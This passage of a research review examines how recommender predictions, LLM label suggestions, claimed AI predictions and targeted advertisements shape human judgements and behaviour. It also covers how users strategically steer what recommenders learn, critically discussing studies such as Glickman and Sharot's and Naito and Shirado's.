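The new model is closer to the viewer's opinion but further from the stored rating. Over many films, if the two models' errors average zero and are unrelated to each other, the new model's true mean squared error would have to be 70 per cent lower than the current model's to score the same. With a at 0.17, it would have to be about a third lower. Real models often make similar mistakes, which reduces this handicap. An A/B test that showed each model's predictions to a different group would also compare the two more fairly, since anchoring would shrink both sets of errors by the same proportion.

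These figures assume that people move towards a prediction in proportion to how wrong it is. The joke experiment supports this for alterations of up to 1.5 stars, but predictions that are further off may have less influence. Adomavicius and colleagues describe an analysis of existing ratings by researchers who suspect that people move away from a displayed rating when it differs greatly from an item's quality.

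A model can still correct its mistakes when it is retrained on contaminated ratings. If the platform retrains its model on the rating of 2.35 and shows that number to a similar viewer, the viewer will report about 2.12, so the error falls from 1 to 0.35 and then to 0.12. Anchoring slows the correction but doesn't prevent it, as long as people keep rating the film. If the first prediction was too low, new ratings may not arrive, because few people will choose the film.

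A platform that has recorded which prediction each person saw can try to calculate the rating they would have given without it. In the example, (2.35 − 0.35 × 3) / 0.65 gives the original 2 stars. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores computational adjustments to ratings known to be biased. But people varied so much in the joke experiment that any adjustment using the same value of *a* for everyone will be wrong for many individuals. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2016), try to recover people's intrinsic preferences from a single snapshot of all the ratings, which is possible only under certain assumptions about the feedback. It would be simpler to hide predictions from a random sample of users and score models on those users' ratings.

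### Labels that a language model suggests

Researchers who use language models to classify text need human labels to check the models' work. Labelling is slow, so they may have a model suggest labels for people to review. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied 410 online crowdworkers to test how this changes the labels.

The study mainly used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the Covid-19 pandemic. Workers decided which of 20 labels applied to each excerpt, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. The other groups saw suggestions from GPT-4 as a plain list, a list attributed to AI, or labels already highlighted on the form.

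Without help, the majority chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With the suggestions on screen, the majority chose 81 to 87 per cent, depending on the display. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8 per cent to between 28 and 38 per cent, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against the workers' labels, using the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of the model's labels that are correct with the proportion of the correct labels that the model finds.

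| Model | F1 against labels from unaided workers | F1 against labels from workers who saw the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns, so the whole increase comes from differences in the people's labels. For one label, "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Unaided workers found only four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, which made data the rarest of the personal motives on the list. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list found 19, which put data level with the second most common motive.

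The workers still read the excerpts when they had GPT-4's suggestions. They failed test questions no more often than the unaided group and spent longer on each excerpt, at 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54, though part of the extra time probably went on a question asking them to rate the suggestions. They also felt more confident. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them.

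Whether the assisted labels were worse is less clear. Unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and someone checking 20 possible labels can overlook a relevant one. GPT-4 may have pointed out some references to data that people had missed, in which case its score of 0.47 is too low. Community workers had labelled excerpts from these conversations before the experiment, and comparing those labels with both sets would help to answer this. Either way, the score of 0.79 is not independent, because GPT-4 helped to produce the labels it was scored against.

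Using one model to suggest labels and testing another might not solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues graded Llama against GPT-4's labels, its F1 score was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the labels of unaided workers. The two models share some labelling tendencies, so labels that have moved towards one model's output will probably raise the other's score.

Machine suggestions do not always influence people this strongly. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), people marked steps of reasoning in specialist texts. Suggestions from fairly mediocre models saved time, and the researchers judged the resulting bias negligible. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence, and that people with subject knowledge or ties to the community might reject more suggestions.

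### From people to a model and back to people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from one group of people into a model, and then from the model into another group of people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

In the first stage, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second at a time and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series that blended a sad expression into a happy one, so the researchers knew the right answers. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Most of this slight bias came from the first quarter of the session.

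The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were again more sad. The network answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15.

The bias grew because people's judgements were noisy as well as biased. They were right only 63 per cent of the time, so the network could not predict many of the labels from the faces. A model matches the most labels of this kind by always giving the more common answer. If 53 per cent of otherwise random labels are "more sad", a model that gives this answer 53 per cent of the time will match about half of the labels, while one that always gives it will match 53 per cent. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with this bias, it classified every array as more sad. When they instead switched just enough correct labels to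 create the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

The network trained on human judgements was still slightly more accurate than the people it had learned from (66 per cent against 63), so anyone who checked only its accuracy would have considered it an improvement.

In the third stage, 50 new people first judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it 33 per cent of the time when the network's answer differed from theirs and almost never when it matched.

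Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the answers people gave before they saw the network's response to the same array. Over the 300 trials, 56.3 per cent of these first answers were "more sad". The figure rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of 50 trials to 61.4 per cent in the last. People had learned the network's bias and were applying it before they saw the network's response.

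### Human partners and false labels

Glickman and Sharot also ran the sequence with people in place of the network. Another group studied the first group's answers, then judged 54.8 per cent of new arrays to be more sad. The first group's figure was 53 per cent, so the bias had not grown significantly. When 50 further people saw this second group's answers, they changed their own in only 11 per cent of disagreements, and their initial answers showed no significant drift.

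The human partners had a much smaller bias than the network and answered less consistently, so there was less to learn from them. The comparison therefore does not show that people resist the influence of other people. To separate the effect of the answers' content from the effect of their apparent source, the researchers ran two more versions in which they misled participants about who or what had produced the answers.

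| Actual source | What participants believed | Answers changed after a disagreement | Average rise in "more sad" first answers from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Believing that the answers they saw came from an AI had a large effect on whether people changed their own after a disagreement. This belief had less effect on their first answers, influencing only how the bias developed over time, whereas the actual source had a clear overall effect. People who saw human answers labelled as AI changed their own about as often as those who saw the network's answers under the same label, but they learned much less bias. How often people defer to a system is therefore a poor measure of how much it changes their later judgements.

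### Accurate systems and a commercial image generator

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling from left to right. They worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, another overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and the third made errors of about the same size in random directions. As in the first task, people gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

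With the biased algorithm, people's estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. In a longer version with only that algorithm, their estimates were about 5 points too high, and the bias grew with practice. The noisy algorithm produced no such bias, which suggests that people learn errors that are consistently in one direction. With the accurate algorithm, people's own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and in a longer version it fell by 3.6 points. The same kind of learning can therefore improve or distort people's judgement, depending on the system.

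People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equal on Glickman and Sharot's standardised measures. The biased algorithm did not increase people's average error, so a company that monitored only the size of its users' mistakes would have missed the change in their judgements.

The last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the images showed White men. Fifty people repeatedly chose which of six faces, of different races and genders, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4 per cent of the time before looking at the generated images and 38.2 per cent afterwards. In a control group of 50 who looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent.

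Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", in which small errors grow as they pass between people and AI. The face experiment shows one round of this, in which bias passed from people to a network and then to new people. The researchers did not train a second network on the new people's answers, so continued growth of the bias is a prediction. The bias could instead level off, since people in the first stage partly corrected their own bias with practice. Companies that train on a mixture of old and new data would dilute it further.

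### Changed minds or changed answers

A viewer whose rating changed may have enjoyed the programme more because of a high prediction, reconsidered their opinion after seeing the number, or simply picked a number near the one on the screen. Most of the experiments on ratings cannot fully separate these explanations, because people saw a prediction for the item before rating it.

Some viewers saw the prediction only after the episode, when it could not have changed their experience of watching, yet the effect was about as large as when the prediction came first. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction influences people as they work out their answer. In the song experiment, people offered to pay more of their own money, which suggests they were doing more than politely agreeing. But people also have to work out a price, and an anchor can influence that price without making the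 song more enjoyable.

Glickman and Sharot's design provides stronger evidence, because participants answered before seeing the AI's answer and so could not copy it. Something that carried over from one trial to the next must have changed, but not necessarily how the faces looked to them. The instructions described the AI as trained for the task, and participants could earn a bonus for good performance. Apart from the AI's answers, they had no way to tell whether they were right. They might reasonably have concluded that they had been missing sad faces, or might just have chosen "more sad" whenever they were unsure.

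Further tests could distinguish these possibilities. If people had only learned to favour one of two buttons, the bias should disappear when they rate the sadness of single faces on a scale. If they were using the AI's answers as temporary guidance, the bias should fade once they work alone and receive reliable feedback. The Stable Diffusion experiment comes closest to such a test, because people made their final choices without generated images on the screen, though still in the same session. Glickman and Sharot did not measure how long any of the effects lasted.

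Taste is harder to test, because there is no correct number of stars. Someone who has just watched an unfamiliar comedy may not have decided how many stars it deserves until they are asked to rate it, so they may have no earlier, clean preference of the kind the term "preference pollution" implies. Their later behaviour, when no prediction is shown, is better evidence. If a high prediction leads someone to give a comedy four stars but they never watch another episode, the prediction has probably changed only the rating.

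## People who act as they believe a machine has predicted

People in the anchoring experiments saw a number or an answer, but a prediction can also affect people who never see it, if they believe a machine has made one. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 people and found that this belief led many of them to turn down guaranteed money.

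### A choice between one box and two

The participant sees two boxes and can take both or only Box B. Box A always holds $1. According to the instructions, an AI system has already predicted the participant's choice, and Box B holds $3 if the system predicted that they would take only Box B, or nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The instructions also state that the contents of Box B can no longer change. The participant learns the prediction only after choosing.

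| Participant's choice | Machine predicted one box | Machine predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more in either column, so anyone who takes only Box B ("one-boxing") gives up a sure dollar. The task is a low-stakes version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. The usual version has $1,000 in one box, a possible $1 million in the other, and a predictor with an excellent record. Naito and Shirado did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, because they wanted to see what people would assume. There was no AI predictor; in Study 1, for instance, the software "predicted" one-boxing for everybody.

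That study had 200 participants. Half saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and the other half saw a wheel that supposedly filled Box B at random. In the robot group 41 per cent took one box, compared with 26 per cent in the wheel group. The wheel group faced no prediction, so those who took one box there evidently gave up the dollar out of confusion or for some other reason. Only the difference of 15 percentage points between the groups can be attributed to the prediction.

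Study 2, with 601 participants, left out the robot. Some people only read that an "AI system" had predicted their choice. Others first chatted with GPT-4.1, which asked about an expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, and had instructions to end by claiming to know what they would do next. One-boxing was 45 per cent among those who only read the description and 42 per cent among those who chatted, compared with 15 per cent in both groups with a random generator. Reading that an AI system had made the prediction was therefore enough to raise one-boxing, and the chat had no detectable further effect.

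Across the two studies, the AI framing raised the share of one-boxers from about 18 to 43 per cent. It multiplied the odds of one-boxing (the number of one-boxers divided by the number of two-boxers) by 3.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70.

### Where the lost earnings come from

Naito and Shirado report that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 per cent, depending on what the machine predicts. Of the participants who faced an AI prediction, 42.9 per cent took one box. If the machine always predicts one-boxing, each one-boxer gets $3 instead of $4, losing a quarter of the possible earnings, so the loss across all these participants is a quarter of 42.9 per cent, or 10.7 per cent. If it always predicts two-boxing, each one-boxer gets nothing instead of $1, so the overall loss is 42.9 per cent.

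Both figures compare the participants with a hypothetical group in which everyone takes both boxes. Since 18 per cent of people took only one box even when the contents were random, the AI framing itself caused a smaller loss, about 6 to 25 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the machine makes the same prediction for everyone. If it is instead right with probability R, whatever the person chooses, then one-boxers, who turn down the sure dollar, get 3R dollars on average, and two-boxers get 1 + 3(1 − R). One-boxers therefore earn more on average when R is above two thirds.

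### Whether one-boxing is a mistake

Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, which is taking both boxes, since the choice cannot affect what is already in Box B. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act reveals. It recommends taking one box, because doing so is a sign that the machine predicted that choice and that the $3 is there. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites a survey in which about 31 per cent of philosophers favoured taking one box and 40 per cent favoured taking both.

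*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that taking both boxes is right against any predictor that could be built today. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. People making the choice then couldn't tell whether they were the simulation, and because the simulation's choice determines what goes in the box, even causal decision theory would recommend taking one box. Naito and Shirado don't call their participants irrational.

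But the evidential defence works only if the machine is accurate enough. With $1,000 and $1 million at stake, any accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough. With $1 and $3, the threshold is two thirds, and participants in the AI groups of Study 2 estimated the machine's accuracy at 62 to 63 per cent on average. At 62 per cent, taking one box has an expected payoff of $1.86 and taking two has an expected payoff of $2.14, so the average participant had no good evidential reason to take one box. Some individuals gave higher estimates. If those estimates explained the choice, one-boxers should have rated the machine as more accurate than two-boxers did, but Naito and Shirado found no significant difference.

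### Predictive binding

Naito and Shirado attribute the behaviour to "predictive binding", in which people constrain a choice because they think a machine has predicted it. This requires both "perceived predictiveness", the belief that the machine's prediction matches what the person expects to do, and "internal coherence", the belief that the person will do what they expect to do. Someone who holds both strongly will see only two possible outcomes, one box with $3 in it or two boxes with $1 between them, and will prefer the $3.

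There is good evidence that people credited the machine with some predictive ability. Estimates were 62 to 63 per cent in the AI groups, compared with about 50 per cent in the random groups. Participants gave these estimates after choosing, so one-boxers could have raised theirs to justify their choice, but two-boxers had no such motive and gave similar estimates.

The evidence for internal coherence is much weaker, because Naito and Shirado inferred it from a statistical model instead of measuring it. In their best model, the estimated probability that a participant reasons in the "coherent" way is 0.68 with an AI and 0.44 with a random generator. They put the probability that the AI figure is really higher at 82.6 per cent, which they accept is not decisive. The random groups could hardly have settled the question, because anyone who thinks the machine is right half the time expects to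 lose $1 by one-boxing, whether or not they link their choice to the prediction, so both kinds of reasoner would behave alike.

The binding model also fits rather badly. On the measure that Naito and Shirado use, where lower is better, it scores 713, while a model with the same rate of one-boxing in every group scores 729. A model with no psychological assumptions, just one fixed rate for the AI groups and another for the random groups, would score about 670. The binding model probably fits badly because it relies on each person's accuracy estimate, and those estimates barely differ between one-boxers and two-boxers.

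Other explanations remain open. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky treated one-boxing as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though their choice could influence a settled outcome without believing that it can. Participants may also have doubted the instructions. Somebody who suspects that the software fills Box B after they click has a good reason to take one box, but the same suspicion gives no such reason if a random generator fills it. The comprehension test checked whether participants understood the rules, not whether they believed them. In a laboratory, a sealed box on the table would leave less room for doubt.

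Rates of one-boxing also vary widely with presentation. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments with almost the same story about a game show. In the first, 84.8 per cent of the participants included in the analysis chose the equivalent of one box, compared with 33.7 per cent in the second. The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the machine had collected its information before the show, asked four comprehension questions instead of two, and recruited from a different website. The paper attributes most of the difference to the extra questions, which made people think about what happens when the machine is wrong. Naito and Shirado's comparison between AI and random groups is still valid, since both groups faced the same payoffs, but the figure of 43 per cent cannot be assumed to hold under other wordings.

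### Job interviews, data coupons and freelance work

Study 3 had 303 people read three hypothetical scenarios. In one, a company has used AI to predict whether a job candidate will interview elsewhere, and makes an offer only if it predicts that they won't. The decision is final, but the candidate hasn't heard it yet. The question was whether the candidate should accept an interview with a second, equally attractive company. Another scenario involved a free data coupon, offered after a phone company had picked out likely light users for a discount. The, third involved a freelancer's application for low-paid work, which might have made them lose priority for a better job.

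People gave up the extra option in 26.7 per cent of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when human experts had, and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction. The odds of giving it up were 1.67 times as high with a human expert as with an AI, so the effect isn't specific to machines.

These answers didn't affect participants' pay, and they could reflect ordinary motives. Only participants who read the version with a prediction learn that the company wants candidates who don't interview elsewhere. A candidate might turn down the second interview out of loyalty to an employer they hope to join, or because they don't trust the word "final". A useful control group would learn what the company wants but read that it chose at random.

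### Five rounds with the same prediction

In Study 4, 201 participants played five rounds, with feedback after each. For about half of them the machine always predicted one-boxing, and for the rest it always predicted two-boxing. One-boxing stayed roughly level in the first group and fell in the second. The machine's accuracy in the second group rose from 48.5 per cent in the first round to 69.3 per cent in the last, only because more participants two-boxed.

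Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling dynamic consistent with predictive binding. Ordinary learning explains it at least as well. In that group one-boxers found an empty box every time, while two-boxers got a dollar. People who switch because a choice earned them nothing are not binding themselves to a prediction, and they may even have stopped believing in it after seeing the machine predict their choice incorrectly. In the other group one-boxers collected $3 each round and saw the machine predict their choice correctly, so they had little reason to experiment. The prediction seems to have changed behaviour by changing the payoffs, much as the bank's forecast in the earlier example raised the interest rate and helped to cause the default. Replacing the AI with a wheel that always left Box B empty would show how much of the fall is due to learning, but the study had no such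 group.

In the last round about 31 per cent still took one box, twice the rate in the random groups of Study 2. Naito and Shirado take this as a sign that people keep believing in the machine after it repeatedly fails. They may be right, but participants didn't know that the machine's rule was fixed, so some may have kept taking one box in the hope of teaching it to predict one-boxing next time, which would have been worth $3. That motive cannot explain the single-round results.

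### Advertisements that work as labels

People can also infer a prediction from what a system shows them. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argue in *An Audience of One* that an advertisement chosen based on someone's browsing acts as an "implied social label". Someone who knows why they are seeing the advertisement can work out what kind of person the advertiser takes them for, and may come to see themselves that way.

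Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the researchers' four studies. After ten minutes online, 188 students saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that their browsing had triggered the advertisement, told others that their age and gender had, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely to say that the advertisement implied sophisticated tastes in food and that they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. The explanation based on age and gender did not raise interest in the coupon.

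As with the boxes, the effect depended on people believing that a system had drawn a conclusion from their own behaviour. The coupon result alone doesn't show a changed self-image, since students could have taken the targeting as a tip that they would enjoy the food. In another of the studies, people who thought their browsing had brought them an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product saw themselves as "greener" and were more interested in giving to an environmental charity, according to The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*. The advertisement had not mentioned the charity, so a tip about the product would not explain the interest in donating.

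Advertisements for outdoor products, however, had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors, and Summers and colleagues conclude that targeting has to be at least moderately accurate to change anyone's self-image. A system that works this way can strengthen an inclination but not create one. Its records will still be misleading, because if an occasional hiker buys the boots partly because the advertisement made them feel outdoorsy, the purchase will look like proof that the system had already judged their interests correctly.

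How much this limit protects people depends on what they find plausible, which can include wrong predictions. Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, cites interviews in which people saw the interests an advertising system had wrongly assigned to them, and many looked for reasons for the mistakes instead of concluding that the system was wrong. Petro's own experiment, with 120 participants, tested unflattering personalised advertisements of the kind that sell weight-loss products and wrinkle creams. It found some support for a temporary shift in how people saw themselves, but not for the proposed explanation that such advertisements make people feel watched. Each of the five groups had only about 24 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect or exaggerated a small one.

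People seem more willing to believe favourable predictions. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play an investment game and then read invented predictions about their future investing, attributed to AI, astrology or a personality test. In the reference group for the analysis, which received favourable predictions, participants rated the AI's predictions 5.1 out of 7 for validity. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.2 points lower, just under the middle of the scale. People who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones. Lee and colleagues measured belief, not later behaviour, but their results are consistent with the finding that participants in the box game believed an AI had predictive ability when they knew nothing about its record.

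Someone who takes a recommendation as a judgement of who they are may also be wrong about why they received it. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, discusses Hao, who treats the LGBTQ+ content in his feed as a clue to whether he is bisexual. The system may show it to him only because he and his wife live in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents. Such clues can be informative, but the paper concludes that people need to know what they are based on.

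In the restaurant study, an explanation based on age and gender removed the effect on interest in the coupon, so telling Hao how his address affects his feed might remove the feed's effect on him. When the true reason is a person's browsing, disclosure strengthens the effect. The advertising industry adopted a small blue triangle, the AdChoices icon, to mark targeted advertisements and ease worries about privacy. Summers and colleagues suggest that the icon itself may cause much of the effect, because a targeted advertisement changes how people see themselves only if they know it is targeted. Surveys at the time found that few people knew what the triangle meant.

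## People who change their behaviour to steer what a system learns

People in the box game and the restaurant study responded to a judgement they thought a machine had already made, but people also respond to judgements a machine has yet to make. A listener who enjoys a song may avoid the "like" button because they don't want a week of similar songs. Researchers call it strategisation when users change their behaviour because they expect a system to learn from it.

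### Ignoring a video you enjoy

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each item according to how much they like it. A strategic user also considers how the response will affect later recommendations. In one of the paper's examples, someone on Instagram enjoys a cat video but prefers many other kinds of video. Suppose, using invented numbers, that watching the video is worth 3 points of enjoyment but will lead the app to replace five later videos with cat videos worth 1 point less each. The naive user watches it, while the strategic user skips it, giving up 3 points now to avoid losing 5 later.

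A strategic user's choice also depends on what they think the app learns from.

| What the user believes | What a strategic user does | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing they do affects later videos | Watches the video and clicks "like" | They enjoy cat videos |
| The app learns from viewing time | Scrolls past quickly | They have no interest in cat videos |
| The app learns only from likes and comments | Watches to the end without clicking "like" | They watch cat videos but don't rate them highly |

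The user enjoys the video equally in all three cases. Researchers can't observe that enjoyment, but they can vary what users believe about the algorithm and whether they expect later recommendations. Naive users will behave the same way regardless, so if behaviour changes, at least some users are strategic.

### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They analysed data from 657 of them, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend new music at the end. They told the rest that the aim was to find out what the general population likes.

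Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third group read nothing about how it worked. The player in fact chose songs at random for everyone, so the groups differed only in their instructions.

People who thought that likes and dislikes mattered most used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought that listening time mattered most. Expecting recommendations also raised the number of likes and dislikes by 3.6 and the number of songs skipped within five seconds by 3.0. Faster skipping leaves time for more songs, and so for more clicks, but an analysis of likes and dislikes per song did not change the researchers' interpretation.

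Participants sometimes do what they think the experimenters want, and telling people that an algorithm tracks the "like" button could easily prompt them to press it. Cen and colleagues argue that this "experimenter demand" cannot explain all their results. Their most convincing argument is that people who expected recommendations were unlikely to guess that the researchers were comparing them with people who didn't, because each participant read only one account of the study's purpose.

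The researchers also cite changes in behaviour that the instructions did not mention as evidence of strategy. People who read about listening time used the like and dislike buttons on 3.0 fewer songs than people who read nothing about the algorithm. However, thinking about listening time could simply have distracted them from the buttons. The researchers' remaining argument is that age groups responded differently to the same instructions. When participants expected recommendations, those under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older ones mainly clicked more. Only the difference in skipping was statistically significant.

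Cen and colleagues found no significant difference in how much a description of the algorithm affected people who expected recommendations and people who did not. If people click to get better recommendations, the description should matter more to those who expect them. Cen and colleagues suggest that people who want good recommendations click "like" more often whatever the description, because they already believe that likes count most. But people who read that likes mattered may also have clicked "like" more often just to do the task well. The effect of expecting recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategisation than the larger effect of the descriptions. It was also stronger among people who used music apps more than once a week, who liked or disliked 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more for everyone else.

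Participants who click more may still be honest, since rating every song truthfully gives the algorithm more information than rating half of them. The evidence that people misstate their preferences comes mainly from what they wrote afterwards. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Another wrote that they avoid giving a thumbs-up to songs they like if they don't want their feed "filled with similar artists/videos".

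Cen and colleagues report that about 47 per cent of participants described strategising in ordinary life. This figure is rough, partly because the question gave examples of the behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes. The researchers also had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

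### Teaching an AI to be fair

People may also change their behaviour when they have nothing to gain from what the system learns. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 per cent.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. Participants who were told that their responses would train an AI to make proposals rejected unfair offers more often than a control group did, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had previously trained one kept rejecting unfair offers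 more often, and the researchers concluded that this had become a habit.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments in which each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, which offered them between $1 and $6. In the first experiment, people who were training an AI they expected to face in a later session rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did. In the second, participants who knew that only other people would face the AI they trained rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, which counts against a purely selfish motive.

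Their generosity cost them very little, because the researchers paid a bonus of 5 per cent of the earnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 therefore put at most 15 cents at risk. People in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that an AI was learning from them, and the control group didn't. Some of the extra rejections may have come from feeling watched. Researchers could test this by showing the same picture to another control group, with an explanation unrelated to training.

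It is also unclear whether participants were trying to teach the AI anything. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the experiment may just have prompted participants to follow a common tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking much about the consequences.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this in three experiments where the AI would learn to respond to proposals instead of making them. Participants would make proposals to the AI in a later session. Accepting unfair offers during training would earn them more money in that session and also in the later one, because the AI would learn to accept unfair offers from them. Participants who trained the AI rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues infer that people rely more on intuition than on deliberate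 calculation when they train an AI. The result is evidence that participants weren't calculating how to earn the most money, but their decision could still have been deliberate, since someone who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to insist on fairness would also have rejected the offers.

### Records that depend on the algorithm

If people respond to the system that is learning from them, their behaviour under one algorithm may not predict their behaviour under another. Suppose the app in the cat-video example switches to a recommender that never reacts strongly to a single view. Engineers test it on old records, which suggest that the user has no interest in cat videos. Under the new recommender, the user would have no reason to skip them and would happily watch one. The test gives the wrong answer even though the user's taste has not changed and the engineers recorded every action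 correctly.

Testing on live users does not fully solve the problem. Cen and colleagues describe a company that tries out a new algorithm and sees people engage with more of its recommendations. The company could wrongly conclude that people prefer the new algorithm, when they actually like its recommendations less and are clicking "like" more often to push it towards better ones.

In performative prediction, the data can depend on the model in use. In the music experiment, the data depended on what people believed about the player, even though it worked the same way for everyone. A news story about how an app chooses videos could therefore change the app's data even if no engineer had changed the model. Withdrawing a model may not restore the old behaviour, because Treiman and colleagues found that people who had trained a system kept their new habits.

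### Users who look more typical than they are

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) argues that people with minority tastes have the most reason to hide what they like. In its model, a new user goes through a short trial, and the platform decides which kind of content to recommend from then on. Some items appeal only to the majority, some only to the minority, and "mainstream" items appeal to both. Users gain a point for watching an item they like and lose a point for watching one they dislike, and what happens after the trial counts twice as much as the trial itself.

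Majority and minority users both like mainstream items, so the platform learns little about which group a user belongs to when they watch one. But once minority users start avoiding these items, the platform learns to treat anyone who watches them as a majority user, unless that person has also watched a minority item.

A rough calculation from the paper's assumptions suggests that a minority user who likes 80 per cent of both mainstream and minority items does very slightly better by skipping all mainstream items in the trial, even the ones they like. The trial is so short that a user sees only about one item on average. If this user watches whatever they like, there is an 18 per cent chance that they watch something mainstream and nothing from the minority category. The platform then sends them majority items, which they never enjoy. They lose 0.29 points on average from this risk and gain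 only 0.27 from the mainstream items in the trial.

In Haupt and colleagues' solution, minority users also watch every minority item, including those they dislike. This doesn't follow from the assumptions of their example, because the platform there already treats anyone who has watched nothing from the other two categories as a minority user. Watching disliked items would help them if the platform assumed that people who had watched nothing belonged to the majority. At least one TikTok user in the researchers' survey does something similar, watching videos from the "correct" categories to the end even when not interested.

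Each minority user who hides their mainstream tastes makes things worse for others in their group. The platform infers that minority users never watch mainstream items, so it becomes more likely to classify a newcomer who watches one as a member of the majority. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, a user would do at least as well if everyone else in their group behaved honestly. The harm arises even though the platform in their model has the same objective as its users.

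The survey of 100 TikTok users in the United States found that nearly 60 per cent did something to curate their feed. The researchers asked what people would watch to get more sport or less make-up content. Most associated videos about beard-cutting and weight loss with sport, and chose American football or weightlifting to see less make-up. More than half relied on traditional ideas about what men and women like. If people steer this way on TikTok, their records will look more stereotyped than their tastes. But the survey did not compare people with common and uncommon tastes, so only the model supports the claim that minorities distort their behaviour more.

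### Steering other people's feeds

Recommenders often use one person's behaviour to predict what similar people will like, so users can also change what strangers see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* surveyed 100 people and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some users do this in groups, such as readers on TikTok who have organised to promote books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

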